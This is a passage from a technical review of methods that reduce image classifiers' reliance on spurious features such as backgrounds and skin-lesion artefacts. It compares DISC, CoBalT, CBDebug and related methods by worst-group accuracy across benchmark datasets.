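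Augmentation alone cut AUROC to 18.6% on ISIC. Generated textures look nothing like artefacts on skin, and Enouen and Galhotra had already raised $\gamma$ to 5 for this dataset so that CBDebug would alter fewer images. When they tested different settings on Waterbirds, the least augmentation gave the highest score (62.5% at $\gamma = 10$, compared with 58.3% at $\gamma = 2$). The spread is again large enough that this could be chance, but nothing in the Post-hoc CBM results on Waterbirds suggests that blending helped. The evidence for CBDebug is strongest for its weighting.

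### Removing concepts without retraining

The simplest response to a concept marked as spurious is to set its weights to zero and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In CBDebug's tests, this helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM got worse because it has far fewer concepts and may have relied on the background instead of the useful ones.

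A small example shows how a model can fail even when its remaining concepts are good. Suppose a bottleneck predicts "waterbird" whenever this score is positive:

$$2 \times \text{water} + 0.5 \times \text{webbed feet} - 1.2$$

The concepts "water" and "webbed feet" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and webbed feet are visible on every waterbird and no landbird. The original model classifies every bird correctly on its usual background and incorrectly on the other. Deleting "water" gives waterbirds a score of −0.7 and landbirds −1.2, so the model calls every bird a landbird and its worst-group accuracy is still zero. The scores still separate the two classes perfectly, and raising the constant from −1.2 to −0.25 would correct every prediction.

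*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports this kind of failure on Waterbirds. In models that use only a few concepts, removing the background concepts without retraining left the classifiers badly calibrated, and a linear bottleneck had almost nothing left to classify with. Retraining on bird concepts alone worked much better and raised worst-group performance by 6 to 13 points. This retraining permits only bird concepts, so the model has no background concept to switch to. In CBDebug's tests of plain retraining, participants listed concepts to exclude, so the retrained model could switch from "lake" to "water", which nobody had marked.

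*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates the result of retraining without doing it. It uses influence functions, which approximate how the best parameters would change if a concept's labels were removed from the training data. This could save a lot of computation with a large model. But the method approximates plain retraining on the same biased data, which left most of the problem in place in CBDebug's tests.

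Removal works better in an ordinary network, which still has hundreds of features after losing a few directions. Vitry and colleagues suppressed the concepts that their gradient score ranked highest, without changing any parameters, and improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The method is useful for someone who has a finished model but not its training data, although it still needs a separate set of images with class labels.

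### Erasing a concept during training

Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, start from the same material as Concept DRO, a set of images with and without a concept. Instead of labelling the training data, they try to stop the network from representing the concept at all. At each of several layers $k$, they fit a CAV $v_k$ to the current features, and they add its squared length to the loss:

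$$\mathcal{L}(W) + \gamma \sum_k \lVert v_k(W)\rVert^2$$

If the features contain no information about the concept, the best linear classifier for it has weights of zero, so a short CAV suggests that the network no longer encodes the concept. Training could also shorten the CAV by scaling up all the features, so Klochkov and colleagues normalise them.

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 79.7% with ERM to 83.9%, but on Waterbirds it fell from 85.5% to 68.2%. These ERM figures are much higher than Yang and colleagues' because the researchers chose the models using validation images with group labels. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features such as backgrounds are harder to remove than high-level ones such as gender because they are more deeply embedded in a network.

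Concept DRO used generated pictures to rebalance training and reached 88.8% on Waterbirds. Klochkov and colleagues erased the background concept using the dataset's own validation images and scored 20 points lower. The two teams trained their networks differently, but the gap suggests that erasing is the worse use of concept images on this dataset. Rebalancing only has to stop the network from benefiting from the background, whereas erasing has to remove all trace of it, which may also remove some features that help recognise a bird.

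### Balancing concepts that nobody has named

Concept DRO and CBDebug need a person or a language model to pick out the spurious concepts, but Arefin and colleagues' CoBalT does not. It learns to divide each image into a few regions, four for most datasets, and matches each region to the nearest entry in a small learned dictionary. One entry might correspond to patches of water and another to tree trunks or wings, but CoBalT works without identifying what each entry represents.

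It then trains an ordinary classifier on a rebalanced sample. For each draw, it picks a concept $c$ with equal probability, then a class $y$, then an image from the set $T_{c,y}$ of images of that class with that concept. The probability of picking the class is

$$p_{c,y} = \frac{|T_{c,y}|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} |T_{c,y'}|^{-\lambda}}$$

The formula doesn't quite match the stated aim of balancing the classes within each concept. Suppose one concept covers exactly the land backgrounds, with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. At the default $\lambda = 1$, the sampler would pick "waterbird" 98% of the time, which reverses the correlation instead of removing it. An even split requires either $\lambda = 0$ or weights that apply to single images rather than whole classes. Reading them as per-image weights fits the text better.

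CoBalT's concepts have no names, so it can't exempt the core ones from balancing. A concept found in only one class is unaffected, because there is no second class to balance it against. But if large bodies are typical of waterbirds and a few landbirds are also large, CoBalT will sample those landbirds repeatedly, and the classifier will learn to give less weight to size.

In practice, this seems to lower accuracy only slightly on the usual test sets. The table gives CoBalT's worst-group accuracy for two ways of deciding when to stop training without human group labels.

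| Stopping rule | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst inferred group | 73.5% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Average accuracy | 74.5% | 90.6% | 81.1% |

These scores are close to or slightly better than Concept DRO's, without using concept images or first suspecting a particular concept. The exception is the CelebA score with the second rule, which is 8 points lower than with the first.

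CoBalT has a clearer advantage when there are several shortcuts. The task in UrbanCars is to classify cars as urban or country, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a fireplug or a cow, are spurious cues. Methods that reduce a model's reliance on one cue tend to increase its reliance on the other. CoBalT reached 80.0% accuracy on the worst group, 3 points more than SPARE, which finds groups by clustering early in training.

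CoBalT's gains were small on ImageNet-9, which tests whether a classifier still recognises objects after their backgrounds change. With backgrounds swapped at random, CoBalT scored 80.1% to 80.3%, compared with 79.2% for ERM and 81.1% for an earlier method called CIM. CIM's higher score contradicts Arefin and colleagues' claim that CoBalT improves on other methods on all the test sets.

CoBalT also assumes that concepts occupy separate parts of an image. Water and birds do, but gender isn't a region of a face, and a digit's colour covers the same pixels as its shape. Arefin and colleagues think this is why CoBalT helps less on CelebA and the digits.

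### Mining concepts and projecting them out

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic concept discovery with group labels and a form of erasing. Its first stage, confidence-guided bias concept mining, trains an image generator to rebuild each picture from $K$ separate concept codes, which encourages each code to represent one attribute. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the codes.

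The next step is to find the codes behind that classifier's most confident decisions. For each class $c$, the method takes the images that the classifier gets right with the most confidence and averages each code $k$ over them to get $\bar E_{c,k}$. The code's score is

$$r_{c,k} = \big|\langle \bar E_{c,k},\, \Delta W_k\rangle\big|$$

where $\Delta W_k$ is the difference between the classifier's weights for the two classes on that code. Codes that score highly for both classes count as spurious, and their values determine a pseudo-label for each image.

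This score measures how strongly a code drives the prediction, so a core concept could just as easily score high. Zhao and colleagues assume that spurious cues are easier to learn and therefore dominate confident predictions. That is plausible for the standard test sets, which researchers chose because networks rely on the spurious cues in them, but it would fail for a class with an obvious core feature.

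On CelebA, the pseudo-labels matched the true attribute for 80% to 99% of training images in three of the four groups. They matched it for only 50.3% in the fourth and most important group, which is apparently blond men.

The second stage trains two sets of small add-on parameters for one frozen network, one set for predicting the class and the other for the pseudo-label. Before each prediction, the method removes from the features any component along the directions that the *other* classifier uses:

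$$\tilde h^{\,y} = (I - B_a B_a^\top)\,h^{\,y}, \qquad \tilde h^{\,a} = (I - B_y B_y^\top)\,h^{\,a}$$

Here $h^y$ and $h^a$ are the features for the class and the pseudo-label, and the columns of $B_y$ and $B_a$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the weights of the two classifiers. If the bird direction and the background direction are at right angles, the projection leaves the bird direction unchanged. At 60 degrees it keeps 87% of the bird direction's length, and at 30 degrees it keeps half. Training with two sets of parameters should keep the angle between the directions large. Group DRO then uses the inferred groups and a second set of groups from XRM.

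The full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, and it trained only about 0.1% as many parameters as the network has. Zhao and colleagues report that it beats all earlier methods that don't use group labels, but they used a vision transformer and took most of the competing scores from the original papers. With that transformer, even ERM scored 75.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 62.6% with a ResNet-50 in Arefin and colleagues' comparison.

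Their own ablation is more informative because every row uses the same network. MetaShift here is another indoor-versus-outdoor version, with 3,499 images.

| Mined labels | Projection | XRM groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% |
| No | No | Yes | 86.3% | 84.6% | 74.9% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% |
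| Yes | No | Yes | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

Mined concepts alone did about as well as XRM's groups, which require no image generator. Projection helped on all three datasets when combined with XRM's groups, but without them it lowered accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this drop. If the pseudo-labels are poor, the directions that the method projects out probably contain some information about the bird.

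Another test supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues took the version that uses projection but not XRM's groups, and trained it with random, mined and true labels. On CelebA it scored 68.5%, 88.7% and 89.8% respectively, so mined labels were nearly as good as true ones. On Waterbirds it scored 75.3%, 83.3% and 90.4%, so mined labels gave only about half the improvement over random labels that true labels did.

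### Filtering out the affected images

Reweighting can't correct a shortcut if the dataset has no examples that break it. In the ISIC archive, one large collection of benign lesions shows coloured calibration patches next to the skin. If no melanoma image has a patch, Group DRO and permutation weighting have no rare group to upweight. One remaining option is to drop the images with patches.

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) finds those images using concepts written in ordinary language. A vision-language model describes each unlabelled image in several ways, and CLIP scores each description by how much better it matches its own image than other images. The vision-language model then trains on pairs of good and bad descriptions until it writes more specific ones. Xiang and colleagues trained it on photographs of plants and animals, then applied it without changes to 29,967 skin images.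 It produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although they had given it no information about patches.

Xiang and colleagues needed labels to choose which concepts to act on. They ranked groups of similar concepts by how well each group identified images from the collection with patches, and kept the top ten. They then removed the 6,463 training images with the highest scores on these concepts and retrained a linear classifier on the rest. The filter had 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall.

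When a patch was inserted into pictures of melanomas that the classifier had recognised, the classifier changed its answer to "benign" in 74.9% of cases before filtering and 59.9% after filtering.

A fall of 15 points is useful, but the patch still causes the classifier to err more than half the time. The filter's figures imply that about 1,200 images with patches stayed in the training set, and all of them show benign lesions. Filtering therefore made patches rarer but no less reliable as a sign of a benign lesion, which may explain why the classifier still relies on them. Pasting patches onto some of the melanomas in the training set would directly weaken the correlation between patches and benign lesions.

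## How much worst-group accuracy improves

In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared DISC with ERM and eleven other methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first three test sets and AUROC for ISIC. The figures after ± are spreads over three runs, presumably standard deviations. They used a DenseNet-121 on FMoW and a ResNet-50 on the other test sets.

| Test set | ERM | Strongest rival | DISC |
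|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1% ± 4.8 | 66.0% ± 3.8 (Group DRO) | 73.5% ± 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% ± 1.9 | 90.6% ± 1.1 (Group DRO) | 88.7% ± 0.4 |
| FMoW | 32.3% ± 1.3 | 35.7% ± 0.3 (ERM with data augmentation) | 36.1% ± 1.8 |
| ISIC (AUROC) | 36.4% ± 0.7 | 45.5% ± 3.6 (IRM) | 55.1% ± 2.3 |

IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment.

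### MetaShift: a large gain on a small test

MetaShift suits DISC because cats and dogs never appear with the same objects in its training set. Group DRO has group labels but gains only 3.9 points over ERM, because there are no training photographs of dogs on beds for it to give extra weight to. DISC can supply the missing combination from its concept bank.

DISC's lead of 7.5 points over Group DRO is about 15 of the 201 test cats or 19 of the 259 test dogs. The spread over three runs understates the uncertainty because every run uses the same test photographs. With a different sample of 201 cats, an accuracy of 73.5% would typically change by about 3 points. Wu and colleagues also report 72.6% for DISC in their ablation table, without explaining the difference.

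Every test photograph shows a shelf, so the two groups are the two classes, cats and dogs. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lower of the two class accuracies, and a model can raise it by labeling fewer images "cat" (or fewer "dog") without getting better at distinguishing the animals.

The averages suggest that much of the gain is of this kind. DISC's average accuracy is 75.5%, only 2.6 points above ERM's. ERM with data augmentation has the same average as DISC, and its worst-group accuracy is 65.7%. If cats were the worst group in every run, accuracy on dogs fell from about 81% with ERM to 77% with DISC. If dogs were the worst group in every run, accuracy on cats fell from about 87% to 78%.

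Such a shift can still be an improvement. A network that associates indoor scenes with cats would label dogs beside shelves as cats, and weakening that association would raise accuracy on dogs while lowering it somewhat on cats. But moving the classifier's threshold might have had a similar effect, and Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

DISC has little imbalance left to remove. If a model had a true accuracy of 75.5% on both animals, chance alone would bring the lower of its two measured scores down to about 73.9% on average in test groups of this size. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the more general point that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows, and that small groups make a very low score more likely. Comparing worst-group accuracy between test sets with different numbers of groups can therefore be misleading.

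### Waterbirds: a gain that uses group labels

DISC improves worst-group accuracy over ERM most on Waterbirds, by 25 percentage points. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, DISC correctly classified about 160 more of that group's 642 test images than ERM did.

Only part of the improvement comes from the concepts. Wu and colleagues also gave the rare groups extra weight on this dataset to make the results more stable. This weighting requires group labels for the training images. Upweighting alone scored 76.2% ± 1.4. If both experiments used similar weights, upweighting accounts for half of the 25-point gain and the rest of DISC for the other half.

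Group DRO, which also uses the labels, beat DISC by 1.9 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the images in the concept bank don't exactly match the backgrounds. LISA, which blends selected training images, was only 0.2 points behind DISC.

Wu and colleagues write that DISC improves on JTT by 2.7 points, but their table lists JTT at 86.7%, which makes the difference 2.0 points. JTT doesn't train on group labels, so DISC had more information in this comparison.

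### FMoW: no clear lead

On FMoW, DISC's worst-group accuracy is 0.4 points higher than that of ERM with ordinary data augmentation, but DISC's spread is 1.8 points, so three more runs could easily reverse the order. DISC beats plain ERM by 3.8 points, but augmentation alone provides 3.4 of those.

A score of 36% is low but far above chance, since guessing among 62 categories would give under 2%. The experiment is good evidence that the task is learnable and that augmentation helps, but it gives no good reason to prefer DISC.

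### ISIC: slightly better than chance on a reversed test

The ISIC test reverses the correlations between artefacts and diagnosis. ERM's AUROC was 36.4%, so it ranked a random benign lesion above a random melanoma about 64% of the time. DISC ranked the melanoma higher 55% of the time. It was the only method compared to exceed 50%, and its 9.6-point lead over IRM is much larger than the spreads.

Methods that need group or environment labels were at a disadvantage, however, because Wu and colleagues gave them labels for only one of the seven artefacts, hair. Group DRO could therefore balance hair but not rulers or ink, and it scored the same as ERM. This setup may be realistic, since a user would rarely have labels for all seven, but it doesn't show how well Group DRO would do with them.

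The trap sets measure how badly misleading artefacts can hurt a model, so DISC's score of 55.1% doesn't estimate how well it would detect melanoma in a clinic. DISC helped a lot on the trap sets but didn't make the model useful there. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) used a different split of ISIC that doesn't reverse the cues. On that split, an ERM ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 95.7% overall and 92.2% on the images without coloured patches.

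### Average accuracy

Methods that improve worst-group accuracy often lower average accuracy. The table compares DISC's average accuracy with that of ERM and the same competing methods as before.

| Test set | ERM | Strongest rival on the worst group | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 72.9% ± 1.4 | 73.6% ± 2.1 | 75.5% ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds | 97.0% ± 0.2 | 91.8% ± 0.3 | 93.8% ± 0.7 |
| FMoW | 53.0% ± 0.6 | 55.5% ± 0.4 | 53.9% ± 0.4 |

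Average accuracy falls only on Waterbirds. The averages there must weight each group by its share of the training set, because a plain average over the test images couldn't exceed 96% with a group at 63.7%. With groups weighted this way, DISC makes about twice as many errors as ERM (6.2% compared with 3.0%) and Group DRO makes even more (8.2%), because both rely less on a cue that is usually right.

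In Wu and colleagues' table for FMoW, ERM with augmentation has an average accuracy 1.6 points higher than DISC's, although they describe DISC as the best method for both average and worst-group accuracy.

### Choosing a checkpoint with group labels

A method that trains without group labels can still benefit from them if researchers use them to choose which checkpoint to keep. Worst-group accuracy tends to fluctuate during training, so the final score depends on that choice.

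Suppose a method's checkpoints vary independently around a worst-group accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 20 checkpoints would then average about 85.6%. A researcher with group-labelled validation images could choose a checkpoint close to the best, while one without them might get 80%. The same applies to choosing the learning rate and other settings.

Papers commonly choose settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. *DDB* (2025) does this for its method, which paints a new animal into each photograph. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same criterion both to choose settings and to decide when to stop training.

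How much validation group labels help depends on the dataset. Zheng and colleagues list results for BAM, which gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network misclassifies. Without these labels, BAM's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.2% to 89.1% on Waterbirds, but from 83.5% to 80.1% on CelebA, where its spread also rose from 0.9 to 3.3. CoBalT's score on CelebA depended even more on the stopping rule.

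Training on the labelled validation images can help much more. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forming environments, apparently on Waterbirds. They then refitted the last layer of each network on validation images, weighting every group equally.

| Source of the environments | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| The network being trained | 78.9% ± 3.6 | 90.3% ± 1.8 |
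| A fixed reference network | 69.0% ± 3.4 | 90.6% ± 1.0 |

Refitting added 11 points to one version and 22 to the other, which erased the 10-point difference between them. A reader who saw only the last column might credit the environments with a result that came mostly from the group labels.

Wu and colleagues don't specify how they chose the final checkpoints for DISC. This matters on MetaShift because its 81 validation images (34 cats and 47 dogs) all show shelves, as the test images do. Choosing a checkpoint on these images would favor models that do well under the test conditions, and it would require no extra labels because the classes are the groups. The choice would also be noisy, since one cat changes validation accuracy for cats by about 3 points.

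*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses validation images more directly. It adjusts the features of training images so that a classifier trained on the adjusted features does better on the validation images with the highest loss. This needs no group labels, but if the validation set is the standard one for MetaShift, the classifier learns from images with shelves.

The validation images in Waterbirds are also informative, even without labels. Whoever built the set had to know the backgrounds to put half of its waterbirds on land, compared with 5% in training. With the training set's mix, the validation set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133.

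Zheng and colleagues' method, NeuronTune, compares each feature's typical value on misclassified and correctly classified images of a class. It switches off features whose typical value is higher on the misclassified images, then retrains the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.2% when it found those features on the validation images and 78.0% when it found them on the training images. Zheng and colleagues point out that the network may already have memorised the training set, which would leave few informative errors.

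### Label-free methods in 2025 and 2026

DISC's results are now more than three years old, and newer methods score higher. The next table shows results on Waterbirds and CelebA, all with a ResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues report the figures for BAM and NeuronTune, and Garg and colleagues report those for ExMap, Group DRO and their own method, NCT. NSF comes from *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

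| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC (2023) | Training | 88.7% ± 0.4 | 93.8% | Not tested |
| NCT (2026) | None | 88.0% ± 0.9 | 92.8% | 86.1% ± 0.9 |
| BAM (2024) | None | 89.1% ± 0.2 | 91.4% | 80.1% ± 3.3 |
| NSF (2025) | None | 91.1% ± 0.6 | 95.7% | 84.3% ± 0.5 |
| NeuronTune (2025) | None | 92.2% ± 0.3 | 94.4% | 83.1% ± 1.1 |
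| ExMap (2024) | None | 92.5% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% ± 0.4 | 92.7% | 89.3% ± 0.9 |

On Waterbirds, the best methods without group labels now beat both DISC and Group DRO. Wang and colleagues reached 93.1% by fitting on validation group labels, so using the labels seems to add little more than a point on this dataset. On CelebA, the label-free methods in the table score 3 to 9 points below Group DRO, although XRM and CoBalT, discussed earlier, have roughly matched it.

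The label-free methods still use different amounts of information. NSF treats images whose features lie closer to the other class's average as members of a rare group. It uses them to estimate what the class average would be if both groups were equally common, then learns from validation images how to shift features towards that average. Li and colleagues report the last checkpoint of each run, so their results don't benefit from selecting a checkpoint.

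NCT sends training images that the network misclassifies to a separate "hard" branch with its own classifier. It uses validation images only to choose the settings and number of branches that give the highest accuracy on the worst *inferred* group. On Waterbirds it scores lower than NSF and NeuronTune, but it also makes less use of the balanced validation set. On CelebA it scores higher than both.

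Papers also disagree about which older methods count as label-free. Li et al. list JTT, CNC and AFR as using no group labels. Zheng et al., Wang et al. and Garg et al. class JTT and CNC as using group labels for validation, and Zheng et al. and Wang et al. say the same of AFR. If the latter three papers are right, Li et al.'s comparison puts NSF at a greater disadvantage than it appears to, because some of the other methods had more information.

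Final scores are a better comparison than gains because the ERM baseline differs between papers. With the same type of network, ERM scored 63.3% to 63.7% on Waterbirds in Garg's and Wu's papers but 72.6% in Zheng's and Li's. DISC's gain of 25 points is therefore larger than NeuronTune's 19.6, although DISC's final score is lower.

*DDB* also lists DISC among methods that use no group labels, which is wrong for Waterbirds. Its DISC figures, including the spreads, match those in the 2023 paper, so they were evidently copied and don't come from an independent rerun.

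*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) compares methods on DISC's version of MetaShift. Its own method, GRSSL, cuts out the animal, generates four new backgrounds for it, and trains the network to produce similar features for the same animal on different backgrounds. It then applies Group DRO. The comparison leaves out DISC, so DISC's row below comes from Wu and colleagues.

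| Method | Group labels used | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 61.3% ± 3.4 | 73.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 67.1% ± 3.5 | 72.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 72.8% ± 0.6 | 77.5% |
| DISC (2023) | None in training | 73.5% ± 1.4 | 75.5% |
| DDB | Validation | 78.2% ± 2.2 | 79.3% |
| DaC | Validation | 78.3% ± 1.6 | 79.6% |
| GRSSL | Training and validation | 81.7% ± 2.2 | 82.6% |

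The ERM and Group DRO scores are within about a point of those Wu and colleagues report, so it is reasonable to put DISC in the same table. GRSSL beats DISC by 8.2 points in worst-group accuracy and 7.1 points in average accuracy.

The three methods above DISC all make images with new combinations of animals and backgrounds. DaC recombines parts of existing photographs, and the other two use image generators. DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced set of validation images, without making new ones. All four methods use validation group labels, but if every validation image in this dataset shows a shelf, the group labels add no information to the class labels.

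High scores on the standard Waterbirds test also don't guarantee robustness to other changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the rare group, and most of the methods it compared lost considerable accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tested a version in which bird and background are 100% correlated. Learning from Failure scored 61.5% on it, down from 79.1% on the standard version, and ERM scored 46.4%, down from 64.9%.

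## What the improvement depends on

DISC differs from ERM mainly in that it blends extra images into the training photographs and uses concept sensitivity to choose them. To separate the effects of blending and selection, Wu and colleagues trained a version that ignores the sensitivity scores and draws concept images at random. They also tested a version that reweights images instead of blending them, and one that computes the scores only once. The table gives worst-group accuracy, or AUROC for ISIC.

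| Version | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Random concepts | 64.5% | 85.9% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| Reweighting | 62.5% | 81.4% | 32.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed scores | 68.3% | 86.5% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Full DISC | 72.6% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

### Random and selected concepts

Random mixing accounts for 89% of DISC's gain over ERM on Waterbirds and 69% on ISIC, but only 23% on MetaShift and none on FMoW. Wu and colleagues conclude that blending alone isn't enough and that the choice of concepts matters. The MetaShift result supports this well. On Waterbirds, however, random mixing comes within 2.8 points of full DISC without identifying which concepts are spurious.

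The candidate lists probably explain much of the difference. Random draws come from the categories the user has already picked for the dataset. On Waterbirds, 14 of the 85 candidates name vegetation or water, so about one random draw in six resembles a background. Eight of the 85 name greenery, and if random mixing adds greenery to waterbirds at that rate, the share of waterbirds shown with greenery rises from 5% to about 14%. On ISIC, all the candidates are colours and textures, and quite a few look something like the artefacts.

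On MetaShift, the list has 224 names, and only four are the spurious objects (sofa, bed, bench and bicycle). Random mixing would add a bed to about two of the 512 dog pictures in each pass over the data, so selection can help much more there.

On MetaShift, using selected concepts instead of random ones also seems to have improved the model's ability to tell cats from dogs. If cats were the worst group in both versions, selection raised accuracy on cats by 8.1 points and left accuracy on dogs at about 77%. If dogs were the worst group in both, accuracy on dogs rose by 8.1 points and accuracy on cats fell by about 2. Much of DISC's gain over ERM, by contrast, could come from trading accuracy on one animal for accuracy on the other.

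The ablation results come without spreads. If random mixing varied as little between runs as full DISC does, three runs would be enough to separate the two on every dataset. But some methods vary much more. IRM had a spread of 3.1 points on Waterbirds, and if random mixing varied that much, DISC's 2.8-point lead over it could be due to chance.

### Fairer starting points

Upweighting the rare groups is a better baseline for these comparisons than plain ERM. On Waterbirds, upweighting alone scored 76.2%. If the random version used the same weighting, random mixing added 9.7 points to that score and selection added another 2.8. Selection would then account for 22% of DISC's gain over upweighting, compared with 11% of its gain over ERM.

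Data augmentation may be another difference between the DISC and ERM runs. In the example commands that Wu and colleagues published with their code, the DISC run on MetaShift turns on an option called "augment_data" and the ERM run does not. The instructions don't explain the option, but it presumably adds ordinary augmentation, such as random crops and flips. ERM with augmentation scored 65.7% on MetaShift and 35.7% on FMoW, beating random mixing on both.

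If the random version also used augmentation, blending in random concepts did not help on MetaShift and lowered the score on FMoW by 3.6 points. Selecting concepts on FMoW would then have mostly recovered that loss, since full DISC scores only 0.4 points higher than ERM with augmentation. On ISIC, ERM with augmentation scored 38.9%, so random blending still adds about 10 points there.

### Reweighting and fixed scores

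The reweighting version gives less weight to images whose features point towards the concepts flagged for their class. Image $j$ has weight

$$w_j = \exp\Big(-\sum_i P_i^{(y_j)} \max\{0,\; \cos(g(x_j), v_i)\}\Big)$$

where $P_i^{(y_j)}$ is the sampling probability of concept $i$ for the image's class, $g(x_j)$ is the image's features and $v_i$ is the concept's CAV. This scored about the same as ERM everywhere except Waterbirds, where upweighting by group probably helped it too. Wu and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that mixing is a key to DISC's success.

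The comparison is unfair to reweighting, because the formula varies the weights too little. The probabilities add up to 1 and no cosine exceeds 1, so every weight lies between 0.37 and 1, and one image can have at most 2.7 times the weight of another. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land needs about 19 times the weight of each waterbird on water (1,057/56) to balance the two backgrounds. Concept DRO, which can shift the weights that far, reached 88.8% on Waterbirds, about the same as full DISC. On MetaShift, even strong weights couldn't help much, since the training set has no dogs on beds to upweight.

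Most of the benefit of selecting concepts came with repeated scoring. Compared with random choice, fixed scores gained 3.8 points on MetaShift and 0.6 on Waterbirds, but lost 0.3 on FMoW and 2.2 on ISIC, so selecting concepts once was clearly useful only on MetaShift. Fixed scores could have done worse partly because they came from a fully trained ERM network.

### The number of clusters

Concept sensitivity is a variance across environments, so it depends on how many clusters DISC makes in each class. Wu and colleagues chose this number using the silhouette score, which is high when images are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. They used two clusters per class on MetaShift and three on the other datasets. On most datasets, the silhouette score tracked test performance well, and DISC beat the best competing method over a wide range of cluster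 numbers.

A small number of clusters, such as three, generally worked best. Wu and colleagues suggest that with more clusters, the score starts to pick up insignificant concepts. Sampling noise may also contribute. With small batches, the noise in a concept's sensitivity is proportional to $(k-1)/k$ for $k$ clusters, so it nearly doubles from two clusters to ten.

On Waterbirds, the clusters captured only part of the spurious attribute, yet DISC still did well. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the method tolerates imprecise environments. But random concepts scored 85.9% there without using environments at all, so poor clusters could do little harm. MetaShift would be a better test because selection matters there, but its clusters matched the true groups well.

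### Concepts missing from the bank

DISC lost little accuracy when Wu and colleagues deleted "sofa" and "bed" from the concept bank on MetaShift, or "bamboo" and "forest" on Waterbirds, because related concepts such as "bedrooms" and "canopy" took their place. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on MetaShift, a negligible share of the 8.1 points that selection adds there, and by 0.9 points on Waterbirds, about a third of the 2.8 points that selection adds.

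This works because similar concepts have similar CAVs. Forests and canopies share leaves and greenness, which may be what the network responds to. Suppose that the cosine similarity between the two vectors is $\rho$. If both have length 1, we can write

$$v_{\text{canopy}} = \rho\, v_{\text{forest}} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; u$$

where $u$ is the part of "canopy" that has nothing to do with "forest". A concept's score in each environment is the product of its CAV with the gradient matrix, so the score for "canopy" splits in the same way. If $u$ has the same score in every environment, then

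$$S_{\text{canopy}} = \rho^2\, S_{\text{forest}}$$

With a similarity of 0.8, "canopy" has 64% of the sensitivity of "forest", which can easily be enough to rank it near the top of the list. DISC then blends canopies into the waterbird pictures, which adds much the same greenery as forests would.

The test was fairly mild, though, because a generated picture of a bedroom almost certainly contains a bed, and "bedclothes" and "headboard" also stayed in the bank. Deleting the entire household category would better show what happens when the bank has nothing close to the true cue.

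The same overlap makes the flagged name a less reliable diagnosis. "Canopy" could be in the top three because the network uses canopies, or because it uses something similar that the bank lacks. After the deletions on MetaShift, the top three concepts for "cat" included "fireplace" and "paisley". Someone who trusted those names might collect photos of dogs beside fireplaces, when the dataset lacked dogs on beds. CCE has the same weakness when its bank lacks the relevant concept.

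Even with a complete bank, the flagged concept may only be correlated with the one the network used. *ICON decomposition* cites an example from CelebA. Beards and neckties both appear almost exclusively in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in nearly the same direction. When researchers steered an image generator along the "necktie" direction, the faces also gained facial hair such as moustaches.

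*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It adjusts fitted CAVs by penalizing overlap between their directions, while trying to keep each one pointing at its own concept. In its experiments, removing a shortcut along an adjusted direction had less effect on correlated concepts. For DISC, this could separate "canopy" from "forest" when both are in the bank. But if "forest" is missing, there is no vector to separate "canopy" from, so the name "canopy" would still be misleading, though accuracy would probably hold up, as it did in the deletion tests.

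A concept close to the actual spurious one is therefore usually good enough for retraining. But before telling a user what is wrong with a dataset, it is safer to treat the top concepts as a hint about the kind of cue involved and to look at the images.

### How removing one shortcut strengthens another

As the experiments with fixed scores suggested, weakening some shortcuts can strengthen others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem directly in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* and named it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another.

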